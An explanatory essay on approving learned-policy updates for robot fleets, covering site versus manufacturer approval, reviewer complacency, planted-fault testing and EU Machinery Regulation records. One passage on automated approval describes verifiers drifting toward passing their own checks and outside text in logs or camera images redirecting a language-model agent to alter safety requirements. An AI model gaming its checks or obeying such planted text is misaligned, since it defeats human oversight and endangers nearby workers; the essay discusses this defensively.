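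## Who should approve an update for a site?

A consequence class sets how much scrutiny an update needs, but someone also has to decide whether the manufacturer, the site or both must approve it before the robots run it. The manufacturer has thousands of test results, while a site with five robots probably employs nobody who has ever trained a policy. But the site's shift manager may be the only person who knows that a packing table moved last week.

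### What each party knows and wants

Five parties could reasonably have a say. These are generalisations about a typical industrial fleet, and particular companies will differ:

| Party | Knows best | Controls | Stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | How it trained and tested the policy, and how the fleet behaves | The update, the signing keys and usually the fallback version | Sells better performance and saves money when all robots run one version; pays for recalls and lawsuits |
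| Integrator | Why the cell has its fences, scanner distances and speed limits | The safety design at handover, often little afterwards | Earns fees for new assessments; may be liable for old ones |
| Site operator | Layout, loads, shifts and recent changes | The floor, the schedule and the power switch | Gains from output; pays for downtime and answers for injuries |
| Workers' representatives | Near misses, shortcuts and where people really walk | Little, unless a law or agreement gives them a veto | Their members suffer the injuries, and may also fear for their jobs |
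| Independent assessor | Standards, and failures at other companies | A certificate or an opinion | Earns a fee, usually from the company under assessment |

The manufacturer has good reason to avoid injuries, since one bad accident can damage sales everywhere. But the manufacturer also chooses how to present its evidence. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) alleged that Tesla compared crashes in its own fleet in which airbags deployed with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The federal category is broader, so the comparison would favour Tesla's software. This is a politician's allegation, not a regulator's finding. A robot manufacturer could likewise count dropped loads more narrowly than the figures it compares them with, and a site manager who saw only the summary would be unlikely to notice.

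### The integrator's duties after a change

A robot arm leaves the factory as partly completed machinery, so *Risk Assessment*, in a manual from the Danish arm maker Universal Robots, makes the integrator responsible for assessing the risks of the whole application. The company's *Integration and Responsibility* also makes the integrator responsible for choosing the correct safety settings, making sure nobody modifies the protective measures, validating the application and keeping the documents.

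These duties follow the second part of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which has clauses on commissioning, on validating the settings of safety functions, and on what the instruction handbook must cover about remote interventions. If a policy update changes part of what the integrator validated, someone has to work out which parts of the old assessment still hold and validate the rest again. SafeWork NSW, the workplace regulator in New South Wales, similarly wants a new risk assessment after a near miss, or when an employer alters a robot's surroundings or uses a process in a new way.

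It is less obvious who should approve an update for a site. The integrator may have finished the job two years ago and may never hear about the update. Machine Design points out that the requirements of Part 2 apply to the integration, not to a particular company, so a factory that assembles its own cell must meet them. By the same reasoning, they could apply to a manufacturer that changes a robot's task remotely, but the parties would do better to settle this in a contract before the first update.

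At present, much of the work of checking an update can fall to the site. Universal Robots' *Software Updates* warns that "robot motions might change" after an update, and asks customers to read the release notes and take questions about their application to their supplier. The company doesn't support downgrading, so a customer who wants the old version back needs a backup from before the update. A site's power to refuse an update is therefore much more useful before installation than after.

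American standards now give users more explicit duties. A third part of the national robot standard, approved in October 2025, covers user requirements that the ISO standards leave out, according to The Robot Report. For mobile robots, A3's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) calls for users to manage changes to the application and its current operating environment. A warehouse that moves a walkway would therefore have a change to manage even if the robots' software stayed the same.

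### Management of change in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have a well-developed procedure for this problem. US rule 29 CFR 1910.119 applies to processes that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Under the text in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the employer must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before any change, those procedures must address:

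- the technical basis for it
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- the time period it needs
- the authorization it requires

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers, including contractors' employees, before the process restarts.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new valve of the same type and rating. New weights should count as a change, even though the file has the same size and interface as the old one, because nobody can write a specification that fixes what a policy does in every scene, let alone show that the new weights satisfy it. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, advice from the US workplace-safety agency, includes "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, along with changes to alarms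 and interlocks.

If a modification is big enough to change the plant's written safety information, the employer must also carry out a pre-startup safety review. Before dangerous chemicals enter the process, the employer confirms that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate, the management-of-change requirements have been met and the operators are trained. An engineer in another country could assess a proposed robot update, but the equivalent of a pre-startup review needs someone at the robot to read the revision number on the gripper and look at where people are walking.

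The team that analyses a plant's hazards must also include at least one employee with experience of that specific process, and the employer must consult employees and give them access to the analysis. The California Labor Code goes further and requires pre-startup reviews to include "knowledgeable operating employees". ISO lists trade unions among the groups that Part 2 can affect and gave them the chance to take part in drafting it, but that does not give them a say over individual updates.

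The rule lets the employer decide who approves a change. For minor, well-understood changes, OSHA suggests a checklist reviewed by one authorized person may be enough. For complex ones, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. OSHA blames temporary changes for a number of catastrophes and recommends setting time limits on them. A robot site could easily create the same risk by leaving a trial policy in place after the trial.

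The model has limits, because a bakery with two leased robots can't afford the process engineers that a plant full of flammable gas usually can. The employer also normally decides to make a change at a plant, whereas a robot's manufacturer can start one remotely. The rule's provisions on contractors help a little. A contractor must tell the employer about any unique hazards its work presents, and the employer must tell the contractor about known hazards in the process. A manufacturer and a site need to exchange much the same information before an update.

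### Tesla's rolling stops

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a release to a limited group of drivers who were trying its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software. It added a "rolling stop" feature for all-way stops, American junctions where every driver must halt. With the feature on, a car could pass through at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions for a car to roll through a stop sign without fully stopping. The driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also needed sufficient visibility, and had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition was not met, the car came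 to a complete stop.

Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January, fifteen months after the release. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. The remedy was another over-the-air update, which disabled the feature. The filing describes the decision as voluntary and reports no known crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). NHTSA's position was that the law on safety defects covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe", Krisher reported for the Associated Press. The timing suggests that NHTSA's view prompted the recall, though the filing doesn't record what anyone argued at the meetings.

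More testing at Tesla would probably not have prevented this, because the software did what its designers intended. The dispute was about whether that behaviour was acceptable, and a manufacturer that approves its own updates decides that question itself, however good its tests are. The lack of known crashes is some evidence that rolling stops weren't very dangerous, but the filing doesn't give the number of rolling stops, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it.

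The case is not a good argument for leaving the decision to customers either. Each driver in a sense approved the feature by switching it on, but the pedestrians at the junction had not agreed to it. A warehouse operator who wants faster robots is in a similar position, because the people on the walkway take the risk. This is the best reason to consult workers as well as managers.

In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the same software under pressure from US regulators, partly because a car might drive straight on from a turn-only lane, according to Fortune (2023). NHTSA opened a further investigation in 2025. Its work with the Maryland Transportation Authority and State Police indicated that one problem might be repeatable, because several incidents had occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since taken action there. A cluster at one intersection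 barely affects a national crash rate, but the local police are likely to know about it.

### Manufacturer, site or both?

The manufacturer could approve updates alone, since it has the test results and the people who can interpret them. It could then fix a fault everywhere at once, no site could block the repair, and it would be clear after an accident who made the decision. Alternatively, each site could decide for itself, since the consequences happen there and only the site can see what has changed. But 40 sites would then repeat the same technical review, most of them badly, and they would still depend on the manufacturer's release notes.

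Under joint approval, the manufacturer states the conditions in which it tested the update. A named person at the site confirms that those conditions hold there, and may refuse the update. The two approvers have different evidence, unlike two release managers looking at the same dashboard. Each may assume the other has checked, but making the manufacturer responsible for the tests and the site responsible for the facts about the building reduces that risk.

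**A factory** is the easiest case because it often has a safety engineer and an integrator it can call, and an update can wait for a planned stop. A large carmaker with its own robotics team could approve updates alone if the robot manufacturer shares its test results for each configuration. The manufacturer could approve alone for a closed cell with harmless parts, but it would miss a new workbench beside an open cell.

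**A rented warehouse fleet** involves more parties. The vendor owns the robots, the warehouse operator controls the floor, and an agency may employ many of the people working there. In the hypothetical fleet with two kinds of gripper, the vendor's inventory might show which robots have the older one, but not that a walkway now passes beside them. The operator knows about the walkway but has no reason to suspect that 80 milliseconds of gripper timing matters. Under joint approval, the vendor would have to write "tested with the newer gripper only", and a supervisor could find the mismatch in a minute by inspecting the robots. The rental contract should name that supervisor and protect their right to refuse the update, because a vendor that charges by the pick has a financial incentive to keep the robots running.

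**A hospital** changes by the hour. A ward may have beds in the corridor tonight that weren't there this morning, and a patient on a drip can't step aside quickly. A remote manufacturer can't keep track of these changes. The nurse in charge can, but shouldn't have to interpret robot tests during a shift. A clinical engineer, who already looks after the hospital's equipment, could confirm stable conditions such as floors, doors and lifts, and agree with ward staff on when to install the update. Rules written for factories may not suit hospitals. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. According to ANSI, the American standard for mobile robots covers industrial environments where people have been trained to work safely with them, but hospital visitors haven't had that training.

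Joint approval works worst in a home with no trained supervisor. A householder can confirm that there are stairs or a toddler, but can't judge whether the robot's tests covered them, and may tap "accept" just to dismiss the message. Visitors and children never see it. ISO's scope also excludes household products. The most defensible arrangement is probably for an independent assessor to take over the site's technical role and examine the update against several types of home before the manufacturer may offer it. The householder would confirm a few plain facts and could still refuse the update. Updates that depend on conditions a layperson can't check, such as floor friction, shouldn't go to homes. Assessment would cost money and slow releases, which is a good reason to keep home robots light, slow and weak enough that few updates need assessment.

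### Expertise and delay

The obvious objection to site approval is that sites lack the expertise to judge a policy and would delay urgent fixes. There is good evidence that they lack the expertise. In March 2026, Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026) told customers that in software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, some network services kept running even when the robot's screen showed them as disabled. The company had found the fault in its own testing. A careful site manager who checked the screen would have wrongly concluded that the services were off, and only someone with the manufacturer's knowledge was likely to find out why the screen was wrong.

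But under joint approval, the site has to check whether the gripper is the one the manufacturer tested, whether the loads are the same and whether people now walk somewhere new. A trained supervisor can answer those questions without having to find such faults or understand model weights. If the manufacturer can't describe its tested conditions in terms a supervisor can check, it may not know them well enough itself.

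Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose each of 40 sites independently has a 95% chance of answering within three days. The chance that they all do is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so a vendor that waited for every site would usually wait longer than three days. Authorization should therefore take effect site by site, so that a slow site holds back only its own robots. The drawback is that the vendor has to support more than one version at a time.

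A site that refuses an urgent fix should also have to say how it will protect people in the meantime. If nobody answers the request in time, the robots shouldn't keep running with a known flaw. The safest default is usually to take them out of service, as long as they can stop safely, rather than install the update automatically.

A site must also be able to refuse an update without unreasonable legal risk. In the Danish version of its notice, Universal Robots disclaims liability for resulting damage or injuries if a customer doesn't update and fails to follow the instructions. A manufacturer has a fair interest in getting fixes installed, but a site may have a good local reason to wait, such as a new version that changes how the arm moves beside a walkway. A contract could let the site refuse without losing its legal protection, provided it states how the update doesn't suit its conditions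 and takes temporary measures against the fault.

### Can software approve an update?

Manufacturers that release often will want software to make some of these decisions, and the case for this is strong for the lowest classes. Software can run the same thousand checks on every version, and sales targets don't affect its results. It can also apply a statistical rule strictly. Zhou and colleagues describe one method that limits the probability of accepting a policy below a performance threshold, and another, the Seldonian framework, that can return no solution when there is too little evidence. For example, a rule might require 95% confidence that a robot drops fewer than 1% of its cartons. That takes 299 clean lifts in a row, or about 470 lifts in total if one carton falls. After 298 clean lifts, the software would still withhold approval, even if a customer were waiting for the update.

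Such guarantees hold only if the data cover the conditions of use. A learned verifier adds another difficulty. Zhou and colleagues warn that if one model both proposes actions and assesses their safety, a shared prediction error can affect both decisions. As an invented example, suppose 5% of candidate policies mistake a crouching worker for a stack of cartons. A separate checker that misses a tenth of these would let through 0.5% of all candidates. If the checker interprets images with the same model as the policy and misses nine tenths, it would let through 4.5%, barely fewer than with no check. Using a different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and two models trained on similar recordings may make many of the same ones.

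Verifiers can also change over time. Zhou and colleagues point out that a verifier can drift towards accepting updates that pass its own checks while the physical risk rises. They want the safety criteria for a new verifier fixed before testing and stored where the verifier can't modify them. They also warn that text in logs or other outside material can redirect a language-model agent, so nothing it reads should be able to change the safety requirements or disable the means of stopping. Outside text can also appear in a robot's camera images, for example on a printed box.

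Automated approval therefore seems reasonable for updates that can't affect motion. It could also work for new policies behind a solid fence, if a named reviewer has approved the tests and pass marks in advance. For an update that alters a site assumption or a safety function, software should be able to block a release but not authorize one. Software can't independently detect a change at the site, such as agency workers starting on Monday, and nobody can hold it responsible for a mistake.

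Software could still do much of the checking. A program that compares the morning's laser scan with the map in the site risk assessment may well spot a moved table more reliably than a busy supervisor. The supervisor would then have to decide whether the new position matters.

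## Can a reviewer judge a learned update, and keep doing so across a fleet?

The usual objection to requiring a person's approval is that it becomes a formality, leaving the site with a delay, a false sense of security and someone to blame. A supervisor who has to decide whether a moved table matters will probably think hard the first time. By the fiftieth update, with a shift to run and no trouble from the previous forty-nine, she may approve it without looking at the table. A good deal of evidence supports this objection, though almost all of it comes from outside robotics.

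### How approval becomes a habit

Some of the best measurements come from AI coding agents, which write and run software and can ask for the user's permission before each command. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

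Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

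Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't protecting their own code. A single coding task can produce dozens of prompts, while a robot site might review an update once a month. The 5% figure is therefore a warning about high volumes, not an estimate for robot sites. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Many of these rejections may be matters of taste, but they show that users can refuse when they are reviewing a whole plan instead of another command.

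*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and a task closer to approving a release, code review. Its data come from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI, and include 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer from about 39% to 21%.

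The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers at this company seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have quickly approved most of the extra work.

The thinner review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, perhaps because reviewers knew which changes were harmless, or because automated reviewers, which covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, caught the faults. He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses many defects and incidents. A software company can also reverse a bad change easily, whereas reversing a robot's update doesn't undo an injury such as a crushed hand.

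Training reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automated aids and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. People also overlook problems that an imperfect aid fails to flag, and follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and beginners make these mistakes, whether working alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent them.

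A green "all tests passed" mark is an aid of this kind, and a supervisor on shift has many competing tasks. But much of this research concerns people watching automation as it runs, as pilots do, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be in a half-hour review of test results.

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency is often too easy an explanation for mistakes, which also depend on the particular decision, the person's skills and the design of the tool. If they are right, a company can improve its reviews by changing what it shows reviewers, which is more promising than telling them to pay attention.

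Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reached a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight that the policies demand. The requirement then creates false security and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. Part of the problem is time, since reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases, as Green put it in a comment reported by Hindi (2025), in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

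An official who checks an algorithm's judgement of a person has a harder task than a supervisor who checks which gripper a robot has, so the poor results in government don't apply directly to robots. The point about responsibility still applies, because after an injury a vendor could point to the supervisor's signature even if nothing she saw could have revealed the fault. Green wants agencies to show evidence that a form of human oversight works before they rely on it, and robot companies should have to do the same.

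### Does outside approval make changes safer?

Many software organisations send important changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves or rejects them. DORA, a research programme now at Google Cloud, examined this practice in *State of DevOps 2019* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), which drew on six years of work and survey data from more than 31,000 professionals. Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The researchers found no evidence that this approval reduced the share of changes that failed. They did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which are riskier.

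Forsgren, Humble and Kim's 2018 book *Accelerate* called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

These are correlations from surveys. The performance measures include speed, so any approval step that takes time will tend to lower the score, even if it prevents some failures. The lack of a correlation between approval and failed changes is more worrying, but DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. If companies with more failed releases are more likely to adopt approval boards, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

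The surveys also concerned a particular kind of approver, someone far removed from the change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that such people may not understand a change's implications, and that treating all changes alike leaves too little attention for the risky ones. It recommends review by a colleague during development, automated tests and additional scrutiny for high-risk changes. This is a good argument against having a head-office board approve every robot update, but a much weaker one against having a supervisor check facts about her own building. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of reading notes on *Accelerate*, approval of high-risk changes alone had no significant correlation with performance. That evidence is second-hand and only a null result, but it suggests that graded approval avoids much of the harm to performance.

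*Implementing technology change*, a report by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, against 1.6% for all changes, but they are also more complex. The FCA questions whether the boards provide much assurance, and a board that never rejects a change is hard to defend. But about 96% of major changes caused no incident, so even a perfect board would have approved well over 90% of them.

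The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents. Those firms may have had other strengths that explain the difference, but the finding is some evidence against dismissing formal oversight. Most of the firms it studied didn't effectively track changes made by outside suppliers. A robot site has the same problem if its vendor can push updates without notice, because staff can't review an update they don't know about.

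### The workload at 40 sites

Suppose the hypothetical warehouse vendor sends two updates a week to all 40 of its sites, and each site spends 30 minutes reviewing each one:

2 × 40 × 0.5 hours = 40 hours a week

That is one full-time job, or an hour a week at each site. If only one update in ten needs site review, the average falls to 4 hours a week across all sites. But the work comes in bursts, because such an update arrives about once every five weeks and takes half an hour at each site, or 20 hours in total.

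Each supervisor then does about ten reviews a year instead of 104, which is far from the conditions in which the coding testers' catch rate fell to 5%. One person reviewing for all 40 sites would have to answer the same questions 40 times in a few days, and by the thirtieth site would probably be copying earlier answers. Spreading the reviews among the sites therefore helps reviewers stay attentive, and it uses people who know the floor.

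The half hour does not include preparing the evidence. The vendor's engineers may need several days to run the tests and record the failures, but they can do most of this once for each configuration and share the results among sites.

### How many unsafe updates would a reviewer stop?

Take 1,000 updates, each proposed for one site, of which 20 are unsafe there. A reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the unsafe ones and wrongly holds a fraction *h* of the safe ones:

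unsafe updates stopped = 20 × *c*

safe updates delayed = 980 × *h*

If *c* is 50% and *h* is 5%, the reviewer stops 10 unsafe updates and delays 49 safe ones. The other 10 unsafe updates go ahead with a signature. With the same 5% rate of wrong holds, the result changes with the catch rate as follows:

| Catch rate | Unsafe updates stopped | Unsafe updates approved | Safe updates delayed | Share of holds that are correct |
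|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 49 | 2% |
| 15% | 3 | 17 | 49 | 6% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |

A reviewer with a 5% catch rate does no better than someone who holds one update in twenty at random. Reviewing all 1,000 updates takes 500 hours, so stopping each unsafe update takes 500 hours at a 5% catch rate and 50 hours at 50%. Spending 50 hours and delaying about five updates is well worth it to prevent a serious injury, but hard to justify for some broken cartons.

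Accurate grading of the updates improves this a great deal. Suppose grading sends 100 of the 1,000 updates to the site, including 18 of the 20 unsafe ones. With the same error rates, the reviewer stops 9 unsafe updates and delays about 4 safe ones, in 50 hours instead of 500. Eleven unsafe updates get through, one more than under full review. If reviewing everything tired reviewers until they caught only 20% of unsafe updates, full review would stop 4.

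The advantage depends entirely on the grading. If the 100 updates were selected at random, about two would be unsafe, and the reviewer would stop one of them. A company should therefore check a sample of the updates that skipped site review to see whether any belonged in a higher class.

These rates are all invented, because no public study appears to have measured how often a site reviewer catches an unsafe robot update. The calculation still shows which numbers a company needs to measure before claiming that its reviews are worth having.

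### What the reviewer should see

A version number and a summary of test results don't give anyone enough information to judge whether an update is safe. A supervisor can walk across the floor and answer a narrower question, such as "We tested this policy with the newer gripper, on dry cartons up to 12 kilograms, with nobody within two metres. Do your robots ever work outside those conditions?"

The vendor should list the conditions it hasn't tested at the top of the evidence, next to the question, because most reviewers will never reach an entry like "older gripper: not tested" on page nine.

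The evidence should also compare the old and new policies on the same scenes, chosen to resemble the site. Suppose the vendor runs both on 100 such scenes:

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy succeeds** | 90 | 4 |
| **Old policy fails** | 6 | 0 |

An update might raise a robot's success rate from 94% to 96% but fail in four scenes that the old policy handled. If all four involve lifting a carton beside a walkway, the reviewer should hold the update, but a reviewer who sees only the two success rates will reasonably approve it. The vendor should therefore list each new failure separately. It should also repeat those scenes, since a learned policy can vary from run to run and some of the four failures may be chance.

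The update record should include a short video of each new failure, because logs can be misleading. In Robo-COP, the system described earlier that retrains its own policy, one language model checks each skill using code and text output, and another checks video frames. Zhang and colleagues show a case in which the text check passed a grasp of a coffee cup, but the video showed the gripper closing above the cup. A supervisor might also notice something in a video that no test measures, such as an arm swinging across the spot where the cleaner usually stands.

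An update can also make old knowledge about the robot out of date. Robo-COP keeps notes on when to avoid the learned policy, and after testing a new version it marks those notes as unverified instead of deleting them. A site could do the same with its own notes. If workers have learned that the robot always pauses before turning, the reviewer should know that nobody has checked whether the new version still does.

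Asking supervisors for the site facts before showing them the vendor's results would probably help. A supervisor who has just written "older gripper, walkway on the left" is more likely to notice a mismatch than one who first sees a green mark. This follows from research on over-reliance, but nobody seems to have tested it with robot updates.

Reviewers also need time set aside for the review, with somebody else running the shift, because people monitor automation badly when they have competing tasks. The vendor should send the evidence several working days before the planned installation, so that a supervisor can ask a question and get an answer.

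Refusing must be as easy as approving. If approval takes one tap and refusal takes a two-page report, the form favours approval. A bonus that depends on the number of picks does too. Managers should also expect most refusals to look mistaken afterwards. In the calculation with a 50% catch rate, 49 of 59 holds concern safe updates, so even a useful reviewer will be wrong about five out of six times she refuses. If her manager criticises her for each unnecessary delay, she will soon stop refusing updates.

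### Planted faults

A company can't learn from ordinary approvals how often its reviewers catch unsafe updates. A supervisor who reviews ten updates a year, of which 2% are unsafe, will see an unsafe one about once every five years. Even if good grading raised the share to 18%, she would see about two a year, and they wouldn't be labelled as unsafe.

The company can instead make up a faulty update, mix its evidence in with that for real updates, and see whether the reviewer holds the update back. For example, the evidence might show that the vendor tested the update only on the newer gripper, when the site has the older one. Anthropic's experiment is a good model because it changed only the text that people saw. A made-up robot update should likewise have no installable file, so that approving it by mistake can't affect a robot. The company should explain the test as soon as the reviewer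 has decided.

Results from one site can't give a precise catch rate. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted faults, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 27% to 73%. If reviewers across the 40 sites catch 60 of 120 planted faults in a year, the range narrows to about 41% to 59%. That is precise enough to show whether review works across the fleet, but not to rank individual supervisors. The company also has to count how often reviewers wrongly hold good updates, since a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the planted faults.

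Planting faults carries risks. A supervisor may assume a real fault is another test and take it less seriously, so every hold must stop the installation until somebody resolves it. Frequent tests may make reviewers refuse anything unusual. Faults that engineers invent are likely to be more obvious than real ones, which would make the measured catch rate too high. The stored evidence must label each test clearly, or an investigator could later mistake it for a real decision.

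The greatest risk is that managers use the scores to punish people. DORA quotes Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's disaster-recovery exercises, as saying that companies should focus on fixing the error instead of reprimanding a person or team. DORA also found that organisations that acted on the lessons from such exercises were 1.4 times more likely to be top performers. This is another correlation from software, but planted faults are also meant to show what needs fixing. If half the supervisors miss the same fault, the evidence they received probably needs rewriting.

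### Tests, staged rollout or a reviewer?

A vendor could spend the same money on more automatic tests or a slower rollout. Which is the better choice depends on the fault:

| Fault | Automatic tests | Site reviewer | Staged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software crashes at start-up | Usually catch it | Has no way to see it | Catches it within minutes |
| The policy gets worse at a common task | Catch it if the tests include the task | Catches it if the evidence lists new failures | Catches it after enough attempts |
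| The site has an untested gripper | Miss it unless the inventory is right | Can catch it by looking | Catches it if the vendor counts that gripper separately |
| A walkway moved last week | Miss it | Can catch it | May reveal it only through a near miss or an injury |
| A dangerous movement occurs once in 100,000 attempts | Miss it without an enormous number of trials | Almost certainly misses it | Probably misses it |

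Automated tests should run before the human review, so the reviewer doesn't have to look for faults that software finds better. According to the FCA, financial firms stressed that automated testing doesn't completely remove the need for manual oversight, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A staged rollout adds evidence from real work, and it is an efficient way to learn whether an update makes robots drop cartons when they work behind a fence. If the robots work beside a walkway, a fault could injure someone, so the reviewer has to decide whether to approve the update before the first robot runs it.

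A reviewer helps most when the danger depends on something only people at the site know, and adds almost nothing if she only rereads the vendor's test summary. None of the three protects much against very rare dangerous movements, which call for a fence or an independent safety function. A site that can't give its reviewers the time and evidence to refuse an update should also rely on such protections, and keep people away from the robots, instead of collecting approval signatures.

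## What do current rules require to be recorded?

Supervisors usually sign off robot updates because of a contract or a company policy. The rules that will soon cover factory robots in the European Union require manufacturers to keep a good deal of information about software versions and changes, but much less about who judged an update safe for a particular building.

The most important of these rules is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists changes to the text. The only amendment listed since the consolidated version of 29 May 2026 is a July law that changes how the EU's AI rules apply to machines.

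The regulation covers machines that companies sell or first put to use in the EU. It excludes motor vehicles, many household appliances and machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. It covers warehouse robots but may not cover some home robots.

### What a machine has to log

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets out what a machine's design must achieve. Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 contain four requirements about software records:

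- The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and make that information easily accessible at all times.
- It must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration.
- Its control system must support a log of data about interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale. The log must cover five years after each upload.
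- If the machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, it must record data about the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and that data must last for one year after collection.

Under these requirements, a supervisor could read the installed version from the robot and check that it matches the one she approved. Because the evidence must include changes to the configuration, a new stop threshold should be recorded even if the program and its version number stay the same.

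It is less clear whether the five-year version log would include a learned policy. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure, such as stopping an arm when someone approaches, but it doesn't define "safety software". A policy for picking up cartons isn't a protective measure, so a manufacturer could leave its versions out. But the same annex requires that no piece the machine holds should fall, and whether a carton falls depends heavily on the policy. The log of interventions may also cover an update pushed remotely. A cautious manufacturer would log every policy version instead of relying on the narrower reading.

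"Self-evolving" is also undefined. The term surely covers a robot that retrains between tasks, as in AgiBot's research loop, but it may not cover a policy that stays fixed between monthly updates. If it doesn't, the one-year requirement wouldn't apply to that policy.

The five-year log and the one-year data exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions do not give a site operator or an injured worker the right to see these records, although a contract or a court might.

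Manufacturers must also keep technical documentation for at least ten years after selling a machine. An authority can request any source code or programming logic in that documentation when checking compliance requires it. But the regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that people can understand, which doesn't cover a model's several billion weights. An inspector would do better to ask for test results under the general power to request any information that demonstrates conformity.

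Suppose a vendor sells a warehouse robot in March 2027 and pushes the early-lifting policy in June 2028. A month later, a carton falls and injures someone, and an inspector requests the records in September 2029. The log of the push should last until June 2033 and the technical documentation until at least March 2037, but any data about the safety system's decisions on the day of the injury may be gone by the time of the request. The inspector could establish that the software changed a month before the accident, but the regulation doesn't require a record of whether a person checked the new policy against the older gripper or the nearby walkway.

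### Planned updates and substantial modifications

The Machinery Regulation does require a new safety assessment after some changes. Under Article 3(16), a change to a machine already in use is a substantial modification only if all of these conditions hold:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

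Article 18 treats whoever makes such a modification as the machine's manufacturer. That person or company must go through the relevant assessment procedure and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine meets the requirements. People who modify their own machines for non-professional use are exempt.

The first condition excludes most over-the-air updates from a robot's own manufacturer, since the manufacturer plans them. The third excludes some dangerous changes by other companies:

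| Who installs the early-lifting policy | Protection the site then needs | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, as a planned update | Any | No |
| Another company, in a way the manufacturer did not foresee | A gate that stops the robot when it opens, wired into the existing safety controls | Probably |
| The same outside company | A plain fence that needs no change to the safety controls | Probably not |

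The falling carton is equally dangerous in all three cases. The definition makes more sense for conventional machines, where a change that leaves the safety controls alone is often minor. An update to a learned policy can make a robot much more dangerous without changing its safety controls.

It also matters what counts as foreseeing a change. A manufacturer might describe the permitted tasks, loads and tests for future policies in detail, or just write that it will improve the robot's software from time to time. Article 3(16) doesn't specify how precise the plan must be, whereas the FDA's guidance on medical devices does.

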